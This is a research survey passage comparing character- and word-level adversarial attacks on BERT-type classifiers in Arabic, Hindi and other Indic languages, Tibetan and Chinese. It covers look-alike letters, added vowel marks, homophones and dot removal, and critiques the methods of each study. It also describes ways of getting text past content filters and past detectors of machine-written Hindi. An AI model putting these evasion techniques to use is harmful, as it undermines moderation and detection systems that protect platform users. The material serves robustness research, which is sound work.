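In *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic* (2021), Alshemali and Kalita replaced letters with similar-looking ones. They took the substitutes from spelling mistakes by learners of Arabic as a foreign language, and sorted the letters into 13 groups. In most groups, the letters differ only in their dots, as with ب, ت, ث, ن and ي, or ج, ح and خ.

The attack ranks the words by misspelling each one in turn instead of deleting it. It then tries every permitted substitution in the most important word and keeps the most damaging one. A second version changes two letters of that word. The attack rejects any substitution that produces a word found in either of two dictionaries, which should keep substitutions from changing the meaning.

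Alshemali and Kalita attacked two older types of network on book reviews with four possible ratings, and two newer models on news articles with seven topics. They used 1,280 texts for each task. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Model | No attack | One letter | Two letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | Bi-LSTM | 80.0 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| Book reviews | CNN | 82.0 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
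| News topics | BERT | 90.0 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| News topics | XLNet | 92.1 | 75.0 | 72.5 |

Changing one letter in each news article of about 275 words made BERT misclassify roughly a quarter of the articles it had originally classified correctly. Changing two letters in each of the five most important words in every book review lowered the Bi-LSTM's accuracy further, to 44.6%.

The Bi-LSTM and the CNN read whole words, so for them the attack mostly amounts to deleting the most important word.

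Alshemali and Kalita didn't test whether people could read the altered text. They cite an English study in which jumbled letters slowed reading by 11%, but altered letters disrupt reading more in Arabic, because it already omits most vowels and the words in these reviews average only four letters. The dictionaries also missed some real words, such as مميع ("thinning agent", as in "blood thinner"), which the attack produced from ممتع ("enjoyable").

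Alshahrani (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Arabic*, summarizes an earlier attack that the same two researchers published in 2019. It breaks the agreement between a noun and its adjective, for example by writing كتاب جميلة ("a beautiful book"), where the noun is masculine and the adjective feminine. Readers see a grammatical mistake but can still understand the phrase. On reviews that the models had all classified correctly, accuracy fell to an average of 47% for a Bi-LSTM and just under 50% for a CNN. Ten native speakers labeled 200 of the altered texts.

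Laatyaoui and Saber (2026), in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, compared look-alike letters with sound-alikes. The sound-alike attack swaps plain and emphatic consonants, such as س (*s*) and ص (*ṣ*), or adds an alef to the end of a word. With one change per review, it lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 74.1% to 71.8%. The look-alike attack lowered it to 69.8%, a much smaller loss than in the 2021 tests. The classifier was a version of BERT pretrained on English, which probably splits Arabic words into single letters, so changing one letter would leave the word's other tokens intact.

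They also showed 100 altered reviews to 20 native speakers for 15 seconds each. The readers noticed the change in 44% of the reviews with sound-alikes or added letters and 52% of those with look-alikes. With 50 reviews of each kind, that is a difference of only four reviews. The test measured whether readers noticed a change, not whether they understood the text. It included no unaltered reviews, so it doesn't show how often readers suspect a change that isn't there.

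### Six attacks on five models

In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) compared attacks on characters, words and sentences. They trained three Arabic BERT-type models (AraBERT, MARBERT and CAMeLBERT) and two multilingual ones (mBERT and XLM-T) to label Arabic tweets as positive or negative. They used 14,700 tweets for training and about 1,080 for testing.

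Three attacks alter characters without first ranking the words by how much they contribute to the model's decision. One adds vowel marks, one substitutes look-alike letters and one respells words as if in another dialect. Two attacks change words, starting with those that contribute most. One replaces words with alternatives that AraBERT predicts, such as "companion" for "friend", and the other swaps conjunctions. The sixth attack paraphrases the whole sentence. The table shows accuracy in percent after each attack, and the average drop in percentage points.

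| Attack | AraBERT | CAMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T | MARBERT | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 95 | 87 | 94 | 99 | |
| Vowel marks | 2 | 15 | 45 | 65 | 94 | 50 |
| Look-alike letters | 0 | 17 | 48 | 73 | 86 | 49 |
| Dialect spelling | 91 | 64 | 65 | 80 | 97 | 14 |
| Word replacement | 81 | 71 | 48 | 50 | 60 | 32 |
| Conjunctions | 36 | 74 | 83 | 55 | 98 | 25 |
| Paraphrase | 14 | 22 | 28 | 11 | 14 | 76 |

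Vowel-mark attacks succeeded 98% of the time against AraBERT but only 5% of the time against MARBERT, assuming they never caused a model to correctly classify a text it had previously misclassified. Paraphrasing succeeded between 68% and 88% of the time.

Paraphrasing did the most damage on average, but it is also the attack most likely to have changed the meaning. Alajmi and colleagues used a summarization program, which can leave things out. Their example begins as "a friend is someone who comforts you in times of hardship" and loses the comforting. No people checked the paraphrases. The evidence that they kept their meaning is a similarity score of 61%, calculated from the angle *θ* between the vectors of the two texts:

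similarity = 1 − *θ*/*π*.

Two vectors at right angles, which have nothing in common, score 50% on this scale, so 61% is weak evidence. The accuracies are also odd, because all five models did far worse than the 50% expected from guessing, even though they received the same paraphrases and the attack wasn't tuned to any of them. This may be because summaries without clear sentiment pushed the models toward one label, while most of the test tweets had the other.

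The results for vowel marks are easier to explain. Alajmi and colleagues removed punctuation, emojis and non-Arabic characters from the tweets, but not vowel marks. The original tweets contained none, so deleting every mark would have completely undone the attack without affecting accuracy on unaltered tweets. AraBERT's fall from 94% to 2% therefore reflects a missing preprocessing step. Optional vowel marks also hurt performance on Farsi questions in TokSuite.

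The marks lowered MARBERT's score by only five points, and removing marks had no effect on the MARBERT classifiers in *Aladdin Genies*. This again suggests that its tokenizer deletes marks, though that wouldn't explain the five-point drop. The marks may have disrupted the program that split words into stems and affixes before tokenization. Alajmi and colleagues attribute MARBERT's resistance to look-alike letters to its varied training text, much of it from social media. That is plausible, since no simple rule reverses those substitutions.

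They also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data. It lowered ordinary accuracy by one or two points and made training 25% to 40% slower. Accuracy rose by an average of 40 points under the paraphrase attack, but by only 11 under the vowel-mark attack and 11 under the look-alike-letter attack. AraBERT still classified only 23% of the tweets with added marks correctly, so the training helped far less than deleting the marks would have.

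### Characters or words

The most damaging kind of change depends on the model. AraBERT lost over 90 points to added marks and to look-alike letters but only 13 to word replacement. MARBERT lost 5 points to added marks, 13 to look-alike letters and 39 to word replacement. Word replacement may have hurt AraBERT less because AraBERT itself supplied the new words, and a model's own predictions are words it rates as likely in that position.

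*Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024) also used one version of AraBERT to attack another, but with more success. The attack accepted a synonym only if it passed a grammar check and the new text stayed similar enough to the original. It succeeded on 51% of hotel reviews and 26% of social media posts. Marks and look-alikes had much higher success rates against AraBERT in the 2026 tests, but normalization can't undo a synonym, because it is a correctly spelled word.

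### Was the 2026 evaluation the first?

The two studies by Alshemali and Kalita predate the one by Alajmi and colleagues, who call theirs the first of its kind to evaluate the adversarial robustness of Arabic language models. Alshalan and Rekabdar (2023) had also already attacked AraBERT and CAMeLBERT by substituting words, in *Attacking a Transformer-Based Models for Arabic Language As Low Resources Language (LRL)*. Alajmi and colleagues cite all three studies and report that the 2023 attack lowered accuracy by up to 37 points.

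The closest precedent is an earlier project by the same first author, Al-Ajmi, and the six attacks in the 2026 paper come from it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Arabic Spam Classifiers* tested eight attacks across every level, from characters to sentences. Vowel marks lowered the spam classifier's accuracy by as much as 95%, and paraphrasing lowered it by 77%. The comparison of several Arabic and multilingual models under attacks at all three levels seems to be new in the 2026 paper.

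### Text without dots

Some Arabic speakers use special keyboards and apps to remove the dots from their social media posts and get past content filters. In *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), Rom and Bar measured how this affects CAMeLBERT. They fine-tuned it on ordinary text, then replaced every dotted letter in the test texts with the most similar dotless character.

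Some of these characters are ordinary letters. For example, ش (*sh*) without its dots is س (*s*). Others, such as the dotless form of ب, no longer belong to the modern alphabet, and the tokenizer turns words that contain them into unknown tokens. Rom and Bar tried three remedies that require no retraining of CAMeLBERT:

- removing the dots from the tokenizer's whole vocabulary, which made 5,852 of its 30,000 entries identical to others;
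- keeping the vocabulary and adding 17,280 dotless spellings, each linked to the entry for the dotted word;
- restoring the dots before classification with a translation model trained on ten million tweets, a form of input purification.

The table shows F1 for sentiment and for finding names.

| Input | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 70.6 | 81.4 |
| Dotless text | 44.9 | 9.2 |
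| Dotless text, dotless vocabulary | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| Dotless text, extended vocabulary | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Dotless text, dots restored | 68.3 | 68.0 |

Changing only the vocabulary recovered more than three quarters of the loss in sentiment analysis and almost nine tenths of the loss in finding names. Most of the damage therefore came from unfamiliar characters rather than missing information. Restoring the dots worked best for sentiment analysis but worst for finding names. Rom and Bar suggest this is because the translation model sometimes produces a word that doesn't belong in the sentence, which matters more when labelling individual words.

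Al-shaibani (2026), in *Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness*, supports this reading. The study compared ordinary Arabic, dotless Arabic, and text in which the 28 letters were arbitrarily assigned to the same 19 dotless shapes. Models performed well with all three on tasks including classification and translation, as long as the spelling was consistent.

This suggests a defense against changed dots as well as missing ones. If a platform removed all dots and trained its classifier on the result, كتاب, كناب and كٮاٮ would become the same input. Attackers could still swap letters with different shapes, such as ك and ل, and removing dots would make some innocent words identical to offensive ones. Neither study tested dot removal against an attack.

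It is less clear how much removing the dots hinders human readers. Early Arabic manuscripts had no dots, but their readers relied on memory as well as context. Rom and Bar write that most native speakers still seem to understand dotless posts, but they didn't test this. Without dots, جنوب (*janūb*, "south") and حبوب (*ḥubūb*, "cereal") look the same, so a reader needs context to tell them apart, and a short post may not provide enough.

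## Hindi, other Indic scripts and Tibetan

Hindi vowel signs are a compulsory part of the spelling, unlike most Arabic vowel marks, which a program can safely delete because readers can manage without them. Changing a Hindi vowel sign can produce a different word. Tibetan syllables are built in a similar way.

A vowel sign replaces the built-in *a* of a consonant letter, so द (*da*) becomes दि (*di*) or दी (*dī*, with a long vowel). The virama removes the *a* to form conjuncts. Hindi speakers usually drop an *a* at the end of a word, so दिन is pronounced *din*.

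### Another vowel, another word

| Change | Written | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| None | दिन (*din*, "day") | 0926 093F 0928 |
| Vowel lengthened | दीन (*dīn*, "poor") | 0926 **0940** 0928 |
| None | रक्षा (*rakṣā*, "protection") | 0930 0915 094D 0937 093E |
| Virama deleted | रकषा | 0930 0915 0937 093E |
| Conjunct reversed | रष्का | 0930 **0937** 094D **0915** 093E |

The signs for short and long *i* have consecutive code points, but a tokenizer with both दिन and दीन in its vocabulary gives the two words unrelated token IDs. A tokenizer that falls back to bytes represents the short vowel as E0 A4 BF and the long one as E0 A5 80, so two of the three bytes differ.

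Breaking a conjunct can instead split a word into more tokens. A tokenizer may well have a single token for रक्षा, but रकषा isn't a word, so it would probably have to use pieces such as रक and षा. Unicode normalization doesn't repair any of these changes. A tokenizer can also break conjuncts itself, because Unicode puts the virama in the same class as the Arabic vowel marks. If it deletes that whole class, it turns every रक्षा into रकषा.

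The effect of changing दिन ("day") to दीन ("poor") depends on the sentence. In आज का दिन अच्छा है ("today is a good day"), a reader would take दीन for a spelling mistake. In यह दिन की कहानी है ("this is the story of the day"), the change produces another valid sentence, "this is a poor man's story". Counting changed characters doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the edit is the same. A dictionary check like the one in the Arabic look-alike attack would reject दीन in both because it is a real word, even though readers would still understand the first sentence. Someone has to read each altered sentence to judge whether its meaning survived.

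### Sound and shape in twelve languages

Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, attacked classifiers in twelve languages of India with changes based on sound or shape. The sound-based changes are:

- exchanging a short vowel and its long counterpart;
- replacing a consonant with another formed in the same part of the mouth, such as क (*ka*) with ख (*kha*), ग (*ga*) or घ (*gha*);
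- exchanging the sibilants श, ष and स.

The shape-based changes replace a letter with a similar-looking one from the same script, such as घ with ध, or reverse the consonants of a conjunct. Some look-alikes are digits, such as the Gujarati ૨ (2), which replaces the letter ર (*ra*) in the word for "warm".

An expert compiled the look-alikes separately for each of nine scripts, and linguists reviewed them. For the sound-based changes, the team made one set for Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and converted it to the other scripts with software. This is easy because Unicode arranges the main Indic scripts in parallel. For example, क is U+0915 and the Bengali ক is U+0995. But letters in matching positions don't always sound the same. Bengali speakers generally pronounce short and long *i* alike, so swapping them produces an exact homophone in Bengali but a difference that Hindi speakers can hear.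 Tamil has no separate letters for most of the consonants in the Devanagari set.

The attack masks each word in turn to find the important ones, then tries substitutes that differ from the original by one character. It requires a score of at least 0.6 on computed measures of similarity. None of these measures checks whether the substitute is a real word, so the attack can turn दिन into दीन.

Ghosh and colleagues tested four BERT-type models on sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and inference (whether one sentence follows from another). For comparison, they ran the attack with arbitrary changes, replacing a vowel with any other vowel or a consonant with any other consonant. The table shows percent accuracy on sentiment analysis, averaged over the languages.

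| Model | No attack | Sound | Shape | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERTv2 | 93.7 | 27.6 | 46.2 | 19.4 |
| MuRIL | 85.5 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 10.1 |
| XLM-R | 81.4 | 23.7 | 37.3 | 17.6 |
| mBERT | 63.6 | 15.0 | 20.8 | 8.2 |

For IndicBERTv2, these averages correspond to success rates of about 71% for sound-based changes, 51% for shape-based changes and 79% for arbitrary changes. The attacks altered between 7% and 18% of the words. Results on inference were similar. The paraphrase results are less informative because the models were only 56% to 61% accurate before the attack, not much better than guessing between two labels.

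Arbitrary changes did the most damage, but they also gave the attack more substitutes to choose from. In Hindi sentiment texts, each word had an average of 3.8 arbitrary substitutes, compared with 2.7 based on sound and 1.1 based on shape, and the damage followed the same order. Ghosh and colleagues themselves explain the difference this way. To learn whether models cope better with linguistically plausible changes, they would have had to give every attack the same number of substitutes. The arbitrary attack also doesn't show the effect of random noise, because it searches for the most damaging change.

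### Vowels, consonants and word length

For IndicBERTv2, Ghosh and colleagues also tested each kind of sound-based change alone. These are the accuracies on sentiment in four of the languages:

| Language | No attack | Vowel length | Consonants | Sibilants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95.8 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 86.5 |
| Bengali | 95.5 | 45.6 | 36.8 | 85.0 |
| Malayalam | 93.9 | 51.7 | 55.8 | 86.4 |
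| Tamil | 94.8 | 34.6 | 92.2 | 94.5 |

Changing vowel length alone made the model misclassify about half of the Hindi texts it had originally classified correctly. Consonant changes were usually more effective than vowel changes. Ghosh and colleagues name Tamil as the only exception, but their results show that Malayalam and Bodo are exceptions too. Consonant changes had little effect in Tamil, where they altered only 2.4% of the words, compared with 15.2% in Hindi. The Tamil result therefore reflects the converted substitution set more than the model's ability to handle Tamil.

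Dravidian languages, which include Tamil and Malayalam, were generally the most robust, possibly because their words are longer. Words in the Malayalam texts average almost nine characters, compared with about four in Hindi, so a single change leaves more of the word intact. Bodo, a Sino-Tibetan language written in Devanagari, was the least robust. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 13.8% under the sound-based attack, perhaps because the model's training data contained little Bodo.

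### Listening instead of reading

Three native speakers of Hindi and three of Bengali judged 50 test sentences in their language. The table shows how often their majority label was correct and their average rating for grammar, presumably out of 5. Each cell gives the score for the original sentences first, then for the altered ones.

| Language | Change | Correct label | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
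| Hindi | Sound | 94% / 90% | 4.6 / 4.3 |
| Hindi | Shape | 98% / 86% | 4.6 / 3.8 |
| Hindi | Arbitrary | 94% / 86% | 4.6 / 3.4 |
| Bengali | Sound | 91% / 82% | 4.2 / 3.9 |
| Bengali | Shape | 94% / 80% | 4.2 / 3.7 |
| Bengali | Arbitrary | 98% / 68% | 4.3 / 3.4 |

Sound-based changes did best, but the judges listened to recordings of those sentences instead of reading them. Listening can show whether an altered sentence still sounds right, but not whether someone who reads दीन on a screen understands "day". The judges read the sentences with look-alikes. In Hindi, altered sentences kept their label no more often with look-alikes than with arbitrary letters, although the judges found the sentences with look-alikes more grammatical. There were only 50 sentences, so a difference of four percentage points represents two sentences.

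### Replacing Tibetan syllables

Tibetan has 30 consonant letters and four vowel signs. Consonants can stack vertically within a syllable, and Unicode gives the lower letters their own code points, so ordinary stacks need no virama. A dot called a tsheg separates syllables, but nothing marks word boundaries. An attacker can therefore alter a letter, a syllable or a word, but needs a segmenter to find the words.

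Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2023), in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, present TSAttacker, which replaces whole syllables. It uses vectors for 7,652 common syllables, learned from the contexts in which they appear, and accepts any substitute whose vector is within 45 degrees of the original's. To decide which syllable to replace first, it gives each syllable *i* the score

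*H*ᵢ = (e^(*S*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*S*ⱼ)) × *D*ᵢ,

where *S*ᵢ is the drop in the model's confidence when the syllable is hidden and *D*ᵢ is the largest drop that any substitute causes. The second factor usually matters more. Hiding one syllable might lower confidence by 0.5 and another by nothing, but this multiplies the first syllable's score by only about 1.6. If the best substitutes lower confidence by 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, the second syllable still goes first.

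The targets were two sizes of CINO, a model for minority languages of China. These are the published success rates:

| Task | CINO-base | CINO-large |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of news titles | 76% | 75% |
| Topics of news articles | 71% | 67% |
| Sentiment | 64% | 66% |

These rates seem to count every text whose label changed, including texts that the model had already misclassified. For sentiment, which has only two labels, the rate for correctly classified texts can be recovered. Let *c* be the share of all texts that went from right to wrong, and *w* the share that went from wrong to right. For CINO-base, 63.8% of labels changed and accuracy fell from 74.3% to 51.9%, so

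*c* + *w* = 0.638 and *c* − *w* = 0.224.

This gives *c* = 0.431, and 0.431/0.743 is a success rate of 58%. The same calculation gives 59% for CINO-large.

TSAttacker changed only about 1.7 of the 16 syllables in an average title, but similar vectors don't guarantee similar meanings, since words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. The attack also doesn't account for how the syllables look, and Cao and colleagues reported no test with readers.

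### Choosing syllables by their picture

Cao, Gesang and colleagues (2024), in *TSCheater*, chose syllables that look alike. For example, བོད ("Tibet") and པོད ("volume of a book") differ only in the top of the first letter. They drew 18,833 syllables in the same font, in white on black, and compared every pair of pictures. Argot used a trained network for such comparisons, whereas TSCheater uses a fixed formula:

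similarity = Σ *t*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / √(Σ *t*ᵢ² × Σ *u*ᵢ²).

Here *t*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the brightness of pixel *i* in the two pictures, each minus the average brightness of its picture. Identical pictures score 1, and TSCheater accepts substitutes that score above 0.8. Because the formula compares pixels in the same position, an extra letter at the start of a syllable can lower the score considerably by shifting everything after it.

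A second version replaces whole words and multiplies the scores of their syllables. Two syllables that score 0.9 each give a product of 0.81, which passes, but scores of 0.9 and 0.85 give 0.77, which fails. Both versions use the same ranking formula as TSAttacker.

The paper reports drops in accuracy instead of success rates. The CINO-base and CINO-large classifiers appear to be the same ones that TSAttacker targeted, so dividing each drop by the original accuracy gives a minimum success rate. On titles, these minimums are 83% and 78% for the syllable version of TSCheater and 54% and 50% for TSAttacker. On sentiment, they are 59% and 55% for TSCheater and 30% and 34% for TSAttacker. TSCheater was clearly stronger and changed fewer letters.

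TSCheater caused a smaller drop than TSTricker for six of the eight classifiers, although Cao and colleagues conclude that TSCheater outperforms existing attacks in effectiveness. TSTricker, an earlier attack by the same group, uses language models to predict substitutes.

### Which altered texts people accepted

*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group then asked people to judge texts that had fooled a model called Tibetan-BERT, drawn from all three attacks. The group first discarded any text in which the number of changed letters exceeded a tenth of the text's length. Three annotators then compared each remaining text with its original and rated it from 1 (definite reject) to 5 (definite accept). A text passed only if all three gave it a 4 or 5.

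The table shows how many texts passed. The last column gives an upper limit on the share of successful attacks that passed, calculated from the accuracy drops on 927 titles and 1,000 sentiment texts.

| Attack | Accuracy drop, titles | Accuracy drop, sentiment | Texts accepted | Share accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 34.2 | 15.7 | 167 | 35% |
| TSTricker, syllables | 51.2 | 30.8 | 29 | 4% |
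| TSTricker, words | 51.2 | 28.7 | 20 | 3% |
| TSCheater, syllables | 47.1 | 28.1 | 162 | 23% |
| TSCheater, words | 50.3 | 28.1 | 215 | 29% |

For example, the syllable version of TSCheater must have changed at least 718 correct labels to wrong ones, and 162 is 23% of 718. The real shares could be much lower. Cao and colleagues write that around 90% of the texts from most attacks either change the meaning or divide the annotators. That figure comes from an earlier English project, and they say their Tibetan work confirms it.

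TSCheater has the most accepted texts partly because its count combines two versions. Its syllable version produced slightly fewer accepted texts than TSAttacker, even though it fooled the model more often. The human ratings therefore don't show that choosing syllables by appearance makes an altered text more acceptable.

The ratings also leave the problem of दिन and दीन unsolved. The annotators saw the original, which makes a changed syllable easier to understand, as in Argot's reading test. The guidelines also allowed a 4 if the changes only slightly altered the text's appearance *or* its meaning. A sentence with པོད in place of བོད could pass because it looks nearly the same, even if it no longer mentions Tibet.

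The 593 accepted texts make up the AdvTS benchmark. Three sizes of CINO averaged 56%, 56% and 57% accuracy on it, so the larger versions did hardly any better.

### Misspelled machine-written Hindi

Classifiers are also used to detect text written by a language model, which an attacker tries to pass off as human. In October 2026, Agrahari, Kumar and Singh released SHAKTI, a benchmark of about a million Hindi texts, and a detector called TRIDENT (*TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, 2026).

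TRIDENT detects machine-written text by translating a text into English and back, then measuring how similar the result is to the original. Machine-written text tends to change less. The best version was 84% to 89% accurate on unaltered texts, depending on the genre. Its accuracy fell to 80% with look-alike characters, 76% with extra spaces and 52% with misspellings.

The published example of a misspelling changes जिम्मेदारी (*jimmedārī*, "responsibility") to जिमेदारी. This removes one म and the virama, which breaks the conjunct but leaves the word easy to recognize. Misspellings may make TRIDENT less effective because a translator tends to correct them, so the text that comes back differs more from the input and the input looks human-written. The fall to 52% may therefore reflect how TRIDENT works more than how models process Hindi.

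The 80% result for look-alikes is harder to interpret because the published example replaces र in भारत (*Bhārat*, "India") with a Latin r, giving भाrत. The two letters share a sound but don't look alike, so the result isn't good evidence about look-alikes such as घ and ध.

*IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil with seven attacks, including misspellings, alternative spellings and deleted characters. The attacks reduced performance most in Hindi, where the macro F1 of the detector based on XLM-R Large fell from 96.0 to 61.3. It fell from 94.2 to 82.5 in Tamil and from 97.7 to 96.2 in Telugu. These figures are averages over all seven attacks, some of which rewrite or add whole passages, so they don't isolate the effect of spelling changes.

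Even under attack, the Hindi detector's AUROC was 99.4%, so it almost always scored a machine-written text above a human one. Accuracy probably fell because the altered texts scored below the cutoff, which had been chosen on clean text. A platform with examples of altered text might recover much of the lost accuracy by using them to choose a new cutoff.

### Languages and tasks still to test

Hindi and Bengali have the most evidence. In *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bengali classifiers, training on attacked texts made the attacks less successful. MuRIL, which covers many Indian languages, held up better than models made only for Bengali. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) reports that irregular spacing lowered language models' comprehension of Bengali from 89.1% to 76.2%, a larger drop than in English. Missing spaces barely affected performance on the Korean exam questions,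 but irregular spaces can also fall inside a word and break up its tokens. Writing the Bengali in Latin letters lowered comprehension less, to 83.8%.

For most of the other languages in the 2024 Indic study, these sources report automatic scores but no judgments from readers. Odia has fewer scores because mBERT's tokenizer turns it into unknown tokens, so Ghosh and colleagues had to leave it out of that model's results. None of these studies covers Sinhala, Burmese or Khmer, whose scripts also use dependent vowel signs. Cao and colleagues suggest that TSCheater would work on Devanagari, but they didn't test this.

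The Indic and Tibetan attacks also provide little evidence about moderation. They targeted sentiment, news topic, paraphrase and inference tasks, not spam or abuse detection, and their adversarial texts came from programs rather than from users trying to get past a filter. They do not cover Hindi written in Latin letters, which is common online. In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) still describe adversarial research on Hindi as limited, and their own experiments concern tampering with training data rather than respelling.

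One untested defense would be to merge short and long vowels before classification, much as SubChar's NoIndex version merges Chinese homophones. This would undo every change of vowel length, but the classifier would then have to tell "day" from "poor" by context alone.

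## What carries over from English and what differs between scripts

The search method for choosing which words to change carried over from English to other scripts with almost no adaptation, but the changes themselves and some of the defenses depend heavily on the script.

### The same search with a new dictionary

*Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) adapts word-substitution attacks designed for English by replacing only the parts that depend on the language. It uses Jieba to split the text into words. For synonyms, it replaces the English dictionary WordNet with HowNet, a Chinese database that breaks meanings into basic units. It also uses a multilingual language model to propose words that fit the context, and adds homophone and look-alike substitutions for comparison.

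The search is the same as in English. It needs only a list of units to rank, so the Arabic, Indic and Tibetan attacks use nearly the same loop.

The attacks targeted a BERT classifier for shopping reviews and a RoBERTa classifier for news topics. Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts from each attack on a scale of 1 to 5. "Consistency" is how well the original label still fits the altered text. Each rating cell lists the score for reviews first, then news.

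| Source of substitutes | Success, reviews | Success, news | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 56.5% | 75.0% | 2.9 / 3.1 | 2.7 / 3.1 |
| Language model | 48.0% | 75.8% | 3.4 / 3.2 | 3.7 / 3.9 |
| Homophones | 49.6% | 86.2% | 4.4 / 4.4 | 4.3 / 3.6 |
| Look-alikes | 31.0% | 59.8% | 3.8 / 3.9 | 3.3 / 3.7 |
| All four | 87.5% | 98.0% | 3.1 / 3.0 | 2.9 / 3.4 |

These attacks had to keep the two texts' computed similarity above 0.9. The paper's headline 96% success rate on reviews comes from a version without this requirement. On news, the requirement made almost no difference, so it probably ruled out very few substitutes there.

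The two methods from English fooled the classifiers but often changed the meaning. HowNet replaced 导演 ("film director") with 领奏 (the lead player in an orchestra), and the language model turned "no Wi-Fi" into "use Wi-Fi". Liu and colleagues explain that classifiers can handle common synonyms, so the HowNet substitutions that fool them tend to be far-fetched.

Homophones had the best consistency on both datasets, though the language model's news texts were more fluent. In one review, 部 (bù, "department") replaced 不 (bù, "not"), turning 不好 ("not good") into 部好. A reader can recover the negation by sounding out the phrase, but the classifier misses it. The good ratings are somewhat surprising, because the homophone attack changed 38% of the text in reviews and 50% in news.

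### Why sound matters more in Chinese than in English

Argot took only two of its five changes from English attacks. The other three, based on sound and shape, were new. English attacks also use sound and shape, but in different ways.

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, tested ten ways of altering text on RoBERTa, an English model. A program altered randomly chosen words without querying the model. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on natural language inference for six of these changes. Accuracy on unaltered text was 90.4%, and guessing would give about 33%.

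| Change | "attacks" becomes, for example | 20% of words | 80% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sound | attaks | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| Last letter removed | attack | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| Inner letters shuffled | aacttks | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| Vowels removed | ttcks | 72.2% | 41.0% |
| Symbols inserted | at:ta:ck:s | 76.0% | 34.7% |
| Look-alike letters | attаcks, with a Cyrillic а | 53.1% | 34.4% |

Changes in sound did the least harm. In Chinese, by contrast, pinyin accounted for more of Argot's changes than any other method, and homophones hid more toxic comments than the other seven disguises in CNTP.

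The number of available substitutes is part of the explanation. Eger and Benz used one network to convert a word's spelling into sounds and another to convert the sounds back into a spelling. Few words changed, because the result was often the original word and the program discarded respellings that sounded too different. In Chinese, an attacker who ignores tone has about eight common characters for each syllable, all of which are already normal characters.

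The substitutes also differ in how much of the original a model can still use. "Attaks" keeps six of the seven letters in "attacks", in the same order, so some of its tokens may still help the model. When 李 replaces 理, an ordinary classifier has no part of the original character to use.

The tests exaggerate the contrast, though, because CNTP disguised the toxic words while the English program picked words at random. Homophones did much less harm in ToxiCloakCN, which also didn't target the toxic words. A fair comparison would disguise the same share of decisive words in both languages.

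Look-alike characters harm English and Chinese models for different reasons. At its lowest level, the English program replaced roughly one letter in 25 (about 20% of the letters in 20% of the words), yet accuracy fell by 37 points. The replacements came from anywhere in Unicode, and RoBERTa splits words at unfamiliar characters. A Chinese look-alike such as 狠 for 很 is usually a familiar character, so the model receives the wrong word instead of fragments.

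### Typing errors across languages

Newer studies test whether language models handle errors equally well across languages. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses MulTypo, a program that imitates typing slips on each language's own keyboard, and covers twelve languages. The study excludes Chinese because people type it through pinyin, so a typing slip affects the pronunciation before it affects the character.

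They tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on inference, exam questions, reading, mathematics and translation. The table shows how much the average score fell, relative to clean text, with one typo per ten words. A negative number means the score rose.

| Language | Script | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | Latin | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
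| German | Latin | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages with both plenty of training data and a familiar script, and that English is consistently among the best. Hindi and Bengali fit this pattern fairly well. But Qwen lost more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic, and Gemma lost nothing in Greek. In Russian, which has its own alphabet and abundant training data, Gemma lost 11.9% but Qwen only 4.7%.

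The averages also cover different tasks for different languages, because not every dataset includes every language. Mathematics was especially sensitive to typos, so a language with a mathematics test could look more fragile than one without. People judged the program's Arabic typos no more natural than random ones, which makes the Arabic results harder to interpret.

### Script or training data?

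TokSuite comes closer to separating the effect of script from that of training data. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each of their fourteen models on 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Italian, Turkish, Farsi and Chinese.

Keyboard errors lowered accuracy by 18% in Italian, 19% in Chinese, 24% in Turkish and 26% in Farsi. Italian and Turkish both use Latin script, but the drop for Chinese fell between theirs. Accuracy in English also fell by 18%, even though the models were trained on more than twice as much English as Italian. Rewriting questions in colloquial language lowered accuracy by 13% to 16% in English, Turkish, Farsi and Chinese.

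The largest drops in accuracy came from changes that only some scripts allow, such as respelling a question in Latin letters, which has no equivalent in English. Accuracy fell by 55% for Farsi in Latin letters and by 60% for Chinese in pinyin without tone marks. With tone marks, the drop for Chinese was 49%, so the marks preserved some of the information that plain pinyin leaves out.

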